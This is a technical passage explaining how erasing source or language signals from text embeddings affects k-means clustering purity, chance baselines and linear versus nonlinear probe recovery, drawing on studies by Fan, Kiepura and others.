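Fan and colleagues tested erasure on news articles from SemEval 2022, a research competition in which systems judged how similar two articles were. They took pairs of articles about similar events and tested whether a search with each article would find its partner in the whole collection. They erased language for pairs with one article in English and the other in Spanish, German or Chinese, and all ten models improved. E5-small ranked the right partner first in 55.4% of searches, up from 31.8%. They erased the news outlet for pairs in which both articles were in English, and retrieval did not improve.

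They attribute the failure to the large number of outlets, many of which contributed only a handful of articles. LEACE moves every outlet's average onto the overall average, which does more damage when the outlet has fewer articles. The average of an outlet with 1,000 articles mostly reflects its house style, because the differences between individual stories cancel out. If an outlet has only one article, that article is the average, so LEACE moves it exactly onto the overall average and deletes everything that distinguished it from other articles. If an outlet has only two articles, they end up on exactly opposite sides of the overall average, even if they cover the same event.

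The 598 executive orders and the other sources in the policy collection are far from this situation, but a researcher who pools articles from many small newspapers could easily run into it. Fan and colleagues propose grouping similar outlets into larger categories, such as local and national papers, and erasing the category instead of the individual outlet, but they have not tested this.

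## How does the number of clusters change the score?

Purity tends to rise as an analyst divides the same documents into more clusters, even if the clusters are unrelated to the labels. GIST-small had the highest topic purity after erasure, 0.549 on bills and news, with 21 clusters. Pairing the same documents at random would make about 1,300 clusters and give a purity of about 0.52.

Splitting a cluster can never lower purity. Suppose the most common label in a cluster is health, with $n$ documents, and the analyst splits the cluster into two parts that hold $a$ and $b$ of those health documents, so that $a + b = n$. The most common label in the first part has at least $a$ documents, and the most common label in the second has at least $b$. Together, the two parts contribute at least $n$ to the purity count, which is what the original cluster contributed. The other clusters have not changed,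 so purity stays the same or rises.

Splitting a cluster leaves the purity score unchanged when the same label is the most common, or ties for most common, in both parts. For example, a cluster of 60 health and 40 defence documents adds 60 to the count of majority-label documents. Two halves with 30 health and 20 defence documents each also add 60 in total. If one part instead has 50 health and 10 defence documents and the other has 10 health and 30 defence, they add 80, so the score rises.

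If an analyst keeps splitting clusters until each holds one document, purity is 1 whatever the labels are, because each document's label is the most common one in its cluster. According to the Stanford NLP chapter, purity therefore can't be used to trade off the quality of a clustering against the number of clusters. The chapter describes the same flaw in mutual information, which measures how much the clusters reveal about the labels.

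### Why real curves can dip

The proof applies when the analyst splits existing clusters. K-means doesn't do that. It starts afresh for each k, and its three clusters may cut across the two it found before. Suppose three health documents lie at 0, 0 and 4 on a line, and three defence documents lie at 6, 10 and 10. These are the best possible k-means solutions:

| k | Clusters | Total squared distance | Topic purity |
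|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 0, 4 / 6, 10, 10 | 21.3 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0, 0 / 4, 6 / 10, 10 | 2.0 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0, 0 / 4 / 6 / 10, 10 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

The third cluster takes one document from each of the first two, so purity falls and then recovers.

Random starting points make the scores more uneven. Xu, Harzallah and Guillet (2019), in *Comparing of Term Clustering Frameworks for Modular Ontology Learning*, ran k-means on technical terms for every k from 2 to 50. They averaged the scores from ten runs at each k, but still describe choosing k from the first peak of a "fluctuating line". A small dip or bump in a purity curve is therefore weak evidence about any particular k.

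The same experiment shows why purity scores from different values of k are hard to compare. Xu and colleagues chose a separate k for each representation of the terms, which belonged to eight classes. One representation scored 0.545 with 27 clusters and another scored 0.391 with 15. Some of that gap could come from the twelve extra clusters. The first representation also scored higher on a version of the Rand index (0.067 versus 0.007), so it may well be better, but the purity scores don't show by how much.

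### The ceiling when there are fewer clusters than topics

When there are fewer clusters than topics, topic purity has a ceiling below 1 as well as a floor. If a collection has 21 topics of equal size, the most common topic in each cluster can contribute at most 1/21 of all documents, so topic purity with k clusters cannot exceed k/21. The ceiling is 0.24 at k = 5, 0.48 at k = 10 and 0.71 at k = 15. If topics differ in size, the ceiling is the combined share of the k largest topics. In a collection with two sources, source purity can reach 1 with only two clusters.

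The maximum topic purity is lower when no cluster mixes sources. If bills and articles cover the same 21 topics equally, there are 42 combinations of topic and source, and each unmixed cluster can contribute at most one of them to the purity score. Topic purity then cannot exceed k/42, or 0.50 at k = 21. A strong source signal can lower topic purity in this way because k-means uses two clusters for a topic, one for each source, which leaves too few clusters for the remaining topics.

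Fan and colleagues did not report source purity, but this ceiling gives some indirect evidence that their clusters mixed sources. If each source has at most 64 documents per topic, as seems likely, and each of the 21 clusters contains only bills or only news articles, then at most 21 × 64 = 1,344 of the 2,613 documents can belong to their cluster's most common topic, for a topic purity of 0.514. All ten models scored well below this limit before erasure, but GIST-small and GIST-base scored above it afterwards, so at least some of their clusters must have combined bills and articles on the same topic. With all three sources the limit is 0.419, and four models (GIST-small, MPNet, GIST-base and GIST-large) exceeded it after erasure. A score below the limit doesn't show that the sources stayed apart, because mixed clusters can also score poorly.

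The limit disappears once k reaches 42, because every combination of topic and source can then have its own cluster. Topic purity would be 1 even though no cluster mixes sources, as in the earlier example of twelve documents in six pairs. An analyst could raise topic purity a good deal by adding clusters, without erasing anything.

### The score to expect by chance

At the other end of the range, with many small clusters, the chance level matters more than the ceiling. For two sources of equal size, there is an exact formula. Suppose a large collection is half bills and half articles, and someone deals the documents at random into clusters of $m$ documents, where $m$ is even. Each document is equally likely to be a bill or an article, so the probability of $x$ bills in a cluster is $\binom{m}{x}/2^m$. The larger of the two counts is $x$ or $m - x$, and its average is

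$$E[\max(x,\,m-x)] = \frac{1}{2^m}\left[\,2\sum_{x>m/2} x\binom{m}{x} + \frac{m}{2}\binom{m}{m/2}\right]$$

The factor of 2 covers the equally likely cases in which articles lead, and the last term covers ties. Since $x\binom{m}{x} = m\binom{m-1}{x-1}$, the sum equals $m$ times the upper half of a row of Pascal's triangle, which is $m\,2^{m-2}$. Dividing by $m$ to turn the count into a share gives

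$$\text{chance source purity} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{m+1}}\binom{m}{m/2}$$

The formula gives an average purity of 0.75 for random pairs, which is easy to check by hand. Half of all random pairs contain two documents from the same source and have a purity of 1, and the other half contain one from each source and have a purity of 0.5, so the average is 0.75. A cluster with an odd number of documents has the same chance level as a cluster with one fewer document, so random clusters of three also average 0.75.

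The formula slightly overstates the chance level in small collections, where assigning one bill to a cluster makes the next document more likely to be an article. For the twelve-document example, the exact chance level is 0.65, while the formula gives 0.69. The difference is negligible in a collection of 2,600 documents, about the size of the one with bills and news. The last column below gives the corresponding chance level for topic purity with 21 equally sized topics.

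| Number of clusters | Documents per cluster | Chance source purity | Chance topic purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 100 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 130 | 20 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| 260 | 10 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 650 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 1,300 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

The average topic purity of very small random clusters is easy to calculate. Two random documents share a topic with probability 1/21. A pair has a purity of 1 if they do and 0.5 if they don't, so the average is 0.52. In a random cluster of three, all the topics differ 86% of the time, which gives a purity of 1/3. Purity averages 0.38 across all random clusters of three.

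For larger clusters, chance source purity is close to $1/2 + 1/\sqrt{2\pi m}$, so its distance above the floor of 0.50 roughly doubles when the analyst uses four times as many clusters. In a collection of this size, individual random clusterings would rarely differ from the average source purities in the table by more than 0.02.

The meaning of a purity score depends on the number of clusters. A source purity of 0.62 after erasure is exactly the chance level for 260 clusters of ten documents, but with 26 clusters of a hundred, it would mean that the clusters still followed the sources to some extent. A topic purity of 0.549 is about six times the chance level at k = 21, whereas 0.55 with 1,300 clusters would show almost no relation between clusters and topics.

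### The test on news and bills

Fan and colleagues checked whether their result for news and bills depended on using 21 clusters. A chart in their appendix plots topic purity before and after erasure against the number of clusters (k), on an axis marked from 5 to 30. They describe the improvement as robust to different k, meaning that purity stays higher after erasure than before it.

The size of the gap at each k is less clear. The paper plots the scores but gives exact figures for this pair of sources only at k = 21, and the caption doesn't name the embedding model. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *deconfounding-embeddings*, released the data and code that plots k-means clusters before and after erasure, so other researchers could repeat the test with more models and a wider range of k.

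The gain from erasure is probably smaller at the left of the chart, where k is small, because the ceiling is lower there. With the probable cap of 64 documents per topic and source, topic purity at k = 5 cannot exceed 0.245. A gain of 0.15, the average at k = 21, would then require a score below 0.10 before erasure, not far above the chance level of about 0.06. Equal gains at different k are also not equal improvements, since a gain of 0.10 would cover more than half the distance from chance to the ceiling at k = 5 but about a ninth of it at k = 30.

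At any single k, however, the comparison is fair, because the documents, labels, floor, ceiling and number of clusters are the same before and after erasure. A larger k inflates both purity scores. If the gap between them is larger than the variation between repeated runs, the clusters follow the topic labels more closely after erasure. Fan and colleagues' chart shows this improvement at values of k other than 21.

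The gap must be zero at both ends of the full range of k. For any embeddings, purity equals the largest topic's share of the documents when there is one cluster, and 1 when there are as many clusters as documents. A small gap at a very large k is therefore weak evidence of whether erasure worked. The gap for news and bills may begin to close at a much smaller k. As k approaches 42, the unedited embeddings no longer lose purity by putting each topic's bills and articles in separate clusters. The marks on the chart stop at 30, below the k where this effect would be strongest.

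### Clusters of unequal size

The chance levels in the table are for clusters of equal size, which k-means rarely produces. Suppose we randomly assign 2,600 documents from two equal sources to 26 clusters, one with 2,550 documents and the rest with two each. The large cluster will have almost the same mix of sources as the whole collection, so chance source purity is only about 0.51, compared with 0.54 for equal clusters. Many tiny clusters have little effect on purity if together they hold few of the documents.

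Even when k stays the same, erasure can change the cluster sizes and therefore the chance level. At k = 21, this effect is too small to explain the main result. With 21 topics of nearly equal size, chance topic purity is about 0.09 if the clusters are equal in size and about 0.05 if one cluster contains nearly everything. A change in cluster sizes could move the chance level by at most about 0.04, while every model gained at least 0.131 on bills and news.

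*Document Clustering Evaluation* gives a simple way to find the chance level for any set of cluster sizes, which is to shuffle the documents, deal them into clusters of those sizes, and compute the score again. The paper shows why the sizes must match, using a 2010 competition in which teams clustered 146,225 Wikipedia articles. One method produced several large clusters and many small ones, and it scored far too well on a measure based on search. Its score stayed above zero after subtracting the score of random clusters that were all the same size, but subtracting the score of random clusters with the method's own sizes showed that it had done no better than chance.

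The same paper describes the random baseline with a formula in which each category's share of a cluster equals its share of the collection. For purity, this gives the lowest possible score, not the score expected by chance, because it ignores the uneven mixes that occur by chance and raise purity. For random pairs of bills and articles, the formula would give 0.50, but the purity expected by chance is 0.75. The two figures are close for large clusters, but for small ones an analyst should shuffle the documents among the clusters and measure the resulting purity.

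### Labels of unequal size

Purity responds less to the number of clusters when one label is much more common than the others. In the collection of bills and orders, bills will outnumber orders in almost any large random cluster, so source purity stays at its floor of 0.69. Even in random clusters of ten, orders outnumber bills so rarely that the chance level is only 0.70. With two equal sources, the chance level for clusters of ten is 0.62, well above the floor of 0.50. The chance level for bills and orders rises noticeably only in very small clusters, reaching 0.74 for clusters of four and 0.78 for pairs.

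For some measures, the sizes of the labels can even reverse the effect of adding clusters. Lei, Bezdek and colleagues (2016), in *Ground Truth Bias in External Cluster Validity Indices*, showed this with the Rand index, the share of document pairs on which the clusters and the labels agree. A pair counts as agreement if the two documents share both a cluster and a label, or share neither. Lei and colleagues randomly divided 100,000 objects into between 2 and 15 clusters, 100 times for each number of clusters. The average Rand index rose steadily with the number of clusters when the objects had five labels of about equal size, but fell steadily when one label covered 80% of the objects. They call this reversal ground-truth bias because the reference labels cause it.

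A short calculation shows where the reversal comes from. Let $S$ be the probability that two random documents share a label. In $k$ random clusters of equal size, two documents share a cluster with probability $1/k$, so the expected Rand index is

$$\frac{S}{k} + (1-S)\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right) = 1 - S + \frac{2S-1}{k}$$

If $S$ is below one half, the last term is negative and moves toward zero as $k$ grows, so the index rises. If $S$ is above one half, the index falls. If $S$ is one half, as with two equal sources, the index doesn't change. Lei and colleagues prove the same rule using a form of entropy.

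In the policy collection of bills and orders, two random documents share a source with probability 0.57, but they share a topic with probability below 0.07 if no topic exceeds the probable cap. Under this rule, the Rand index for the same random clusters would fall with k when computed with source labels and rise with k when computed with topic labels. An analyst who compared the two curves might think that finer clusters were separating topics and mixing sources, even though the clusters were random.

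Lei and colleagues tested 26 measures based on pairs of objects and found this bias in the Rand index and four simple functions of it. They did not test purity, which is not based on pairs. Purity's bias cannot reverse direction, because splitting a cluster never lowers purity, whatever the labels are. At most, unequal labels can make purity rise so little that the score is practically flat, as with bills and orders.

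The adjusted Rand index (ARI) showed no such bias for purely random clusters. But Lei and colleagues also tested clusterings that each reproduced one true group exactly and divided the rest at random. ARI then rose with the number of clusters for one set of group sizes and fell for another. Real clusterings are also partly right, so correcting for chance may not remove every effect of the number of clusters, though Lei and colleagues caution that clusters from a real algorithm may not behave like their random ones. Comparing scores at the same number of clusters, as Fan and colleagues did, avoids most of the problem.

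### Choosing k without topic labels

Fan and colleagues set k to the known number of topics, which is sensible for a benchmark because it is the smallest k at which topic purity could reach 1. A researcher who pools unlabelled bills and articles cannot choose k this way, because the number of topics is unknown.

Even a labelled collection doesn't have one correct number of topics. An analyst interested in the coding scheme's 220 subtopics might reasonably ask for 220 clusters. With bills and news, each cluster would hold about twelve documents, and chance purity for the major topics would be about 0.20, more than twice its level at k = 21.

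*Document Clustering Evaluation* reports that the organisers of the Wikipedia competition asked for roughly 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 clusters. They chose these numbers from the size of the collection, before they had extracted any categories. They ended up with 36 categories only because they had decided to keep those with more than 3,000 documents. The paper calls the number of categories subjective and recommends comparing scores across several cluster counts instead of insisting on 36 clusters to match the 36 categories.

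Xu and colleagues decided against keeping the number of clusters, k, near the number of classes, because a better clustering might exist at another value. They looked for a k that did well on four measures together and settled on 15 to 27 clusters for their eight classes of ontology terms. Two of the measures, including purity, need the correct labels, so a researcher without labels could not follow the whole procedure.

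Guessing too few or too many clusters can cause problems. If the researcher asks for 10 clusters and the collection has 21 equal topics, at least 11 topics will not be the most common in any cluster, however good the embeddings are. If she asks for 100, a topic can easily split into separate clusters for bills and articles, so she may miss subjects that the two sources share. Erasure makes this split less likely but may not prevent it.

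For this researcher, the test over a range of k is more useful than the result at k = 21, because it doesn't rely on knowing the number of topics. It supports erasing the source if she is likely to choose between 5 and 30 clusters, but gives her less guidance if she wants hundreds. She cannot compute topic purity at any k, but she knows where each document came from. She can compute source purity for several values of k and compare each score with the score after shuffling the documents among clusters of the same sizes.

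## Does better grouping by topic mean that the source cannot be recovered?

No, topic purity can rise considerably while a simple classifier can still tell the sources apart. When Kiepura and colleagues measured both on the same policy documents, one of their erasers raised topic purity by almost a third, yet a linear probe could still identify the source with an AUC of 0.892.

### The test on held-out documents

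Kiepura and colleagues randomly divided the 3,208 bills, orders and articles into two halves with the same mix of sources. They fitted each eraser on one half and applied it unchanged to the other. They then ran k-means with k = 21 on this held-out half and computed topic purity. They also trained and tested new probes on the held-out half using five-fold cross-validation. They repeated the whole procedure with five random splits.

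The probes have to be trained on the edited embeddings because erasure can move a signal without removing it. A probe trained on the original embeddings would then fail even though the signal could still be recovered.

The test also has to use documents that were not used to fit LEACE. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that on the fitting documents, the best linear probe under the usual logistic loss gives every document the same score. Its AUC on those documents is therefore always exactly 0.5, which is no evidence about other documents.

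The test compared four erasers. Each applies one linear formula to every document, and only the first needs source labels:

- LEACE with source labels is the method from the 2025 experiment.
- LEACE with cluster labels treats k-means clusters as if they were sources. Kiepura and colleagues tried between two and eight clusters and kept the number that gave the most clearly separated groups. If the clusters match the sources exactly, this is the same eraser as the first.
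- Removing the top principal component deletes the single direction in which the embeddings vary most, in the hope that source causes the largest differences.
- The last eraser uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few directions in a large dictionary. The dictionary had 3,072 directions, with at most 32 active for any document. Kiepura and colleagues picked the 32 directions whose activity was most informative about a document's k-means cluster, then used LEACE to erase the documents' positions along them. This can remove up to 32 dimensions.

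The table gives the results for the small E5 model.

| Eraser | Linear source AUC | Topic purity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.242 |
| Top component removed | 0.892 | 0.318 |
| LEACE with cluster labels | 0.879 | 0.320 |
| LEACE with source labels | 0.658 | 0.352 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.713 | 0.263 |

With source labels, topic purity rose almost as much as Fan and colleagues found for the same model (0.237 to 0.356), so nearly all of the gain seems to carry over to new documents.

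### Higher purity with the source still visible

Removing the top component achieved about 70% of the purity gain that LEACE achieved with source labels, but only about a third of the reduction in AUC. LEACE with cluster labels had about the same results as removing the top component.

The geometry of three sources suggests why. Their average embeddings form a triangle. Deleting one direction can flatten the triangle into a line, but the averages usually still lie at different points on that line, so a linear probe can still use the gaps between them to identify the source. K-means responds mostly to the largest gaps, so the first deletion improves its grouping by topic the most.

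The collection of Swiss court rulings in German, French and Italian fits this account. Removing one component raised the share of searches that found the same ruling in another language among the top ten results from 0.492 to 0.897, while the linear AUC for language was still 0.906. Removing a second component raised the share only slightly further, to 0.968, but lowered the AUC to 0.634.

In the policy documents, the two most variable directions contain 97% of the space that separates the source averages. Removing both might therefore lower the AUC well below 0.892, but Kiepura and colleagues tested this only on court texts.

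The same pattern holds beyond E5-small. With erasers fitted separately for ten embedding models, removing the top component on average raised topic purity on the policy documents by 0.110 and lowered the linear AUC by only 0.077. GIST-large had the largest purity gain, 0.156, but its AUC fell by 0.071. E5-small had the largest fall in AUC, 0.113, and a below-average purity gain of 0.085. Across the ten models, the correlation between the fall in AUC and the gain in purity is about 0.01. Ten models are a small sample, and most of the falls in AUC were similar, but a researcher could not have used the purity gains to guess which model had lost the most source information.

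### A weaker source signal without better topics

The sparse autoencoder made the source much harder to recover than removing the top component did, but its clusters followed the topics less closely. With E5-small, its purity was 0.263, barely above the 0.242 of the unedited embeddings, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.033 across splits.

Across the ten models, this eraser lowered the linear AUC by 0.257 on average and raised purity by 0.003. Purity rose for five models and fell for the other five, by at most 0.034 in either direction. With MiniLM, the autoencoder lowered the AUC by 0.275 and purity by 0.027. LEACE with cluster labels lowered MiniLM's AUC by only 0.124 and raised purity by 0.119.

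Part of the explanation is that the autoencoder makes a broad edit, changing the policy embeddings by about a third of their total variance. Kiepura and colleagues compared it with a simpler edit of the same size, which deletes the top 20 or 21 principal components. The simpler edit gave a lower linear AUC, 0.687, so the autoencoder's low AUC need not mean that it found the source more precisely. Deleting the components also reduced topic purity to 0.215, below its level before any erasure. Topic purity with the autoencoder was 0.284 in this comparison, which used separately trained networks.

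Deleting so many of the largest differences should lower purity. After source, topic is probably among the main reasons the documents differ, so some of the top 20 components must help separate health from defence or education. Without them, k-means has to group documents by smaller, noisier differences. LEACE with source labels avoids most of this damage because it removes only the two dimensions in which the source averages differ.

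The two edits have nearly the same linear AUC, 0.687 and 0.658, but their topic purity differs by 0.137. A low AUC alone is therefore not evidence that a clustering is useful.

### What a linear probe can miss

A low linear AUC doesn't show that the source is gone either. Belrose and colleagues proved that linear guardedness requires the sources to have equal averages but places no condition on their spread. In an example with eight documents, the first coordinate is 5 for health and −5 for defence, and the second is 1 or −1 for bills and 2 or −2 for articles.

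| Topic | Bills | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Health | (5, 1) and (5, −1) | (5, 2) and (5, −2) |
| Defence | (−5, 1) and (−5, −1) | (−5, 2) and (−5, −2) |

Bills and articles both have a mean embedding of (0, 0), so LEACE leaves the embeddings unchanged. With k = 2, grouping by topic gives a total squared distance of 20, while grouping by the sign of the second coordinate gives 202. K-means therefore groups by topic, and topic purity is 1.

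No linear probe can do better than chance here. Every bill has another bill at the opposite point, and every article has another article at the opposite point. If a linear score ranks a bill above an article, it must rank the opposite bill below the opposite article, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. But the square of the second coordinate is 1 for every bill and 4 for every article, which identifies the source every time. A neural network can learn an equivalent rule by adding two hidden units, one that responds to positive values of the coordinate and one to negative values, to get the coordinate's absolute value.

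In real embeddings, the difference in spread can be much smaller and still reveal the source. Suppose an embedding has 384 independent coordinates, normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for bills and 1.1 for articles. In a single coordinate, a random article is further from zero than a random bill only 53% of the time. Using the sum of the squares of all 384 coordinates as a score gives an AUC of about 0.97. Real coordinates are correlated, which would lower this figure, but a network can still combine many small differences.

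Even a classifier without hidden units can reveal a document's source if it has more than two classes. For example, a classifier with three classes can use the scores $-u$, 1.5 and $u$, where $u$ is the document's second coordinate, and pick the class with the highest score. Each score is linear or constant. All the bills are assigned to the class with score 1.5 and all the articles to the other two, so the predicted class identifies the source.

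*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves a general version of this result. Linear erasure limits what a classifier's predictions can reveal about the attribute when the attribute and the predicted label both have two values. This limit does not hold for classifiers with more classes, such as one that sorts documents into 21 policy topics.

### What neural networks recovered after LEACE

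Kiepura and colleagues tested nonlinear recovery using a small neural network with two hidden layers. The next table covers their US Supreme Court case summaries, which come from three sources, and the Swiss rulings, for which the erased attribute is language. "Search" is the share of searches that found the matching document among the top ten results.

| Eraser | US: linear AUC | US: network AUC | US: search | Swiss: linear AUC | Swiss: network AUC | Swiss: search |
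|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.626 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.492 |
| Top component removed | 0.882 | 0.979 | 0.721 | 0.906 | 0.997 | 0.897 |
| LEACE with cluster labels | 0.699 | 0.905 | 0.787 | 0.577 | 0.924 | 0.969 |
| LEACE with true labels | 0.615 | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.577 | 0.923 | 0.969 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.727 | 0.803 | 0.770 | 0.615 | 0.838 | 0.916 |

After LEACE with the true labels, a linear probe was not far above chance on either collection, but the network reached an AUC of 0.880 for the source of the US summaries and 0.923 for the language of the Swiss rulings. The gap also appeared in tests on pairs of sources or languages, and in a set of Swiss laws. In all of these tests, the linear probe's AUC after LEACE was at most 0.648 and the network's was at least 0.833.

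The ranking of the erasers depends on the probe. The linear probe recovered the least about the source after LEACE with true labels, while the network recovered the least after the sparse autoencoder. Search worked better after LEACE than after the autoencoder on both collections, even though LEACE left more for the network to recover.

Kiepura and colleagues give no neural-network AUC for the policy documents, so the 0.658 measures only what a linear probe could recover from them. A network would probably do better, as it did on the court texts, but we don't know by how much. It would have fewer examples to learn from, because the held-out half of the policy collection has about 1,600 documents, less than half as many as either court collection.

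### Erasers for nonlinear signals

One response is to also erase what nonlinear probes can use. Some earlier methods add nonlinear features to the embedding and then apply a linear eraser to the enlarged embedding. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against linear probes of the enlarged embedding. In the eight-document example, one could add the square of the second coordinate as a third coordinate and then erase the third, but the second would remain and a network could square it again.

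The erasure method Obliviator trains a series of neural networks to edit the embeddings. Each network reduces a measure of statistical dependence between the embedding and the attribute, which reaches zero only when the two are independent. The training also aims to keep other information visible, which conflicts with reducing the dependence.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, take a different approach. Their method, short for manifold aware concept erasure, edits the embeddings in many small rounds:

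1. It trains a neural network to predict the unwanted attribute from the current embeddings.
2. For each embedding, it finds the direction in which a small change would most affect that prediction.
3. It keeps only the part of this direction along which nearby unedited embeddings also vary, so that the edited embedding still resembles a natural one.
4. It moves the embedding a short way, by at most a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

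The network is retrained from scratch every eight rounds, because removing the easiest signal can expose another. The strongest version, MANCE++, begins with LEACE and another quick edit, which removes the two directions in which the groups' spreads differ most. In the eight-document example, that quick edit would remove the second coordinate, leaving nothing that reveals the source.

Avitan and colleagues tested the method in 119 settings. Thirty-nine used internal states of language models and covered three attributes, such as the gender of the person in a short biography. The other 80 used image embeddings. In each setting, they trained a new neural network on the edited data, tested it on held-out examples, and recorded how far its accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common label. They also checked how much the edit reduced accuracy on a second attribute that it should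 preserve, such as the person's profession.

With a loss of up to three percentage points allowed on the second attribute, the network still scored 18.6 points above guessing after LEACE in the language-model settings. Adding the edit for differences in spread reduced this to 8.9 points, so unequal spread seems to account for about half of the remainder. MANCE++ reduced it to 0.0, averaged over the 37 of 39 settings in which the method stayed within the limit. With a one-point limit, MANCE++ left 1.6 points but met the limit in only 33 settings.

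These figures somewhat favour MANCE++, because Avitan and colleagues report methods that work in rounds at the round with the least leakage on the test examples, while a one-step method such as LEACE has only one result to report. They also say that the results were measured with one kind of probe and are not a guarantee, so a stronger network might still recover something. They did not test document clustering, and the effect of MANCE on topic purity is unknown.

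*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) offers a guarantee only under ideal conditions. Its method trains one network to compress an embedding into a code and another to rebuild the embedding from the code plus the erased attribute. If the code is fully independent of the attribute and the rebuilding is perfect, the code contains everything except the attribute. The proof also assumes that the attribute is unrelated to the rest of the content, and real training may achieve neither full independence nor perfect rebuilding. On biographies embedded with the language model BERT, probes predicted gender from the code with about 56% accuracy, roughly chance, and profession with about 74%. At the same level of gender accuracy, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 56% to 61%.

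K-means might cluster even a perfect code of this kind poorly. The guarantee concerns how much information the code contains. Reversibly stretching or bending the space preserves that information but changes the distances that k-means depends on, so topic purity could fall even if the code kept all the information about topic. Anyone who clusters after a nonlinear edit would have to measure topic purity again.

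### When better grouping is enough

Recoverable source information may do no harm in clustering and search. Both rely on distances, so a signal that only a trained network can extract may have little effect on the results. On the Swiss rulings, the share of successful searches almost doubled after LEACE, from 0.492 to 0.969, although a network could still identify the language with an AUC of 0.923. An edit like this is enough for a researcher who wants to find bills and articles about the same policy.

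On the policy documents, the broad edits made the source harder to recover than removing the top component did, but they produced worse topic clusters. They also slightly reduced accuracy on unrelated legal search tasks, by 0.006 to 0.020 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

This defence covers uses that rely on distances alone. If the researcher later trains a neural network on the same embeddings, for example to predict whether a policy proposal succeeded, the network could use whatever source information remains. Kiepura and colleagues leave open when that information affects later uses.

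Recoverability matters most when someone has a reason to look for the erased attribute. He et al. consider hospitals that share embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The embeddings can also reveal whether a patient has had a chest tube, an invasive treatment that the hospital did not mean to disclose. Another hospital in the project could train a model on its own patients' records and apply it to everyone else's embeddings. That hospital could use any kind of model, so neither accurate diagnoses nor a low linear AUC would protect the patients.

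## Does an even mix of sources in each cluster show that the source is gone?

An even mix is weak evidence of erasure, because k-means can produce one from embeddings that still identify the source of every document. For example, when Fan and colleagues clustered a collection of bills and tweets, the four clusters they plotted had a much more even mix of sources after LEACE. But when Kiepura and colleagues fitted LEACE on half of that collection, a linear probe on the other half still reached an AUC of 0.609, compared with 1.000 before erasure.

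An uneven mix is much stronger evidence than an even one. If k-means runs without the source labels and its clusters still match the sources better than shuffled clusters would, the embeddings must contain information about the source.

### Why a match proves more than a mismatch

Suppose k-means divides bills and articles into two clusters, one 90% bills and the other 90% articles. Guessing each document's source from the nearer cluster centre would then be right 90% of the time. The points equally far from both centres form a flat boundary, so this guess is a linear rule, the same kind that a linear probe fits. The clusters may reflect something correlated with the source, such as length or date, but the source is still predictable from the embeddings.

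If each cluster is instead half bills and half articles, this linear rule has failed to separate the two sources. But k-means found the rule without using the source labels, so one of the many other linear rules might still separate them.

For example, suppose the average bill and the average article lie 1 unit apart in one direction, and each source's documents vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1. The gap is ten standard deviations wide, so a linear probe can separate the sources almost perfectly. Suppose the documents also vary along a second direction, unrelated to source, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. Dividing the documents by source lowers their mean squared distance to the cluster averages by $1^2/4$, or 0.25. Dividing them at the middle of the second direction lowers it by $2/\pi$, or 0.64. With k = 2, k-means therefore divides them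 along the second direction, and source purity is 0.50, the lowest possible, even though the source information has not been erased. K-means would divide these documents by source only if the gap between the averages were about 1.6 or more.

This dependence on directions of large variance is general. *Solving clustering as ill-posed problem* (2022) restates a result by Ding and He about a relaxed version of k-means, in which a document need not belong wholly to one cluster. In this version, the best division into k clusters depends only on the first k − 1 principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. That means one direction for two clusters and 20 for 21 clusters, so a weaker source signal is more likely to affect the result when there are more clusters. Real k-means assigns each document to one cluster, so it follows this pattern only approximately.

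Variance is also a poor guide to how reliably a model encodes something. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a small neural network that had learned to output two features of its input, one simple and one complex, and did so perfectly on new examples. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complex one for about 5%. A plot of the top principal components showed clear clusters for the simple feature and no visible trace of the complex one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the underlying experiments, adds more simple features one at a time. With four simple features, the complex one was hard to make out in the plots without labels. These were small networks trained on artificial data, but k-means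 would have the same difficulty with any embeddings whose variance is distributed this way.

### Court summaries that do not cluster by source

The same thing happens in real embeddings of the US Supreme Court summaries before any erasure. In the earlier comparison, a linear probe identified the three sources almost perfectly from either model's embeddings, but the clusters matched the sources far better with E5-small (ARI 0.74) than with MiniLM (ARI 0.08).

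The contrast is sharper when the collection contains only the 4,101 summaries from Oyez and LexisNexis. K-means formed two clusters with both models, matching the number of sources. The ARI was 0.85 for E5-small and close to zero for MiniLM.

Kiepura and colleagues again attribute the difference to how much of the source signal lies in the leading principal components. With two sources, the linear signal lies along the line that joins their average embeddings. They measure the squared cosine of the angle between this line and the first principal component. It was 0.98 for E5-small (an angle of about 8 degrees), so dividing the documents along their most variable direction nearly divides them by source. For MiniLM it was 0.05 (about 77 degrees), so the same division is only weakly related to source.

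They repeated both measurements with all ten embedding models on five collections, again choosing the number of clusters that separated the groups best. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the ten models.

| Collection | Attribute | Match between clusters and attribute (ARI) | Share of signal in leading components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss rulings, German and French | Language | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
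| Policy documents | Source | 0.59 to 0.68 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| News articles | Language | 0.01 to 0.78 | 0.20 to 0.93 |
| Swiss laws, three languages | Language | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| Oyez and LexisNexis summaries | Source | 0.00 to 0.88 | 0.03 to 0.98 |

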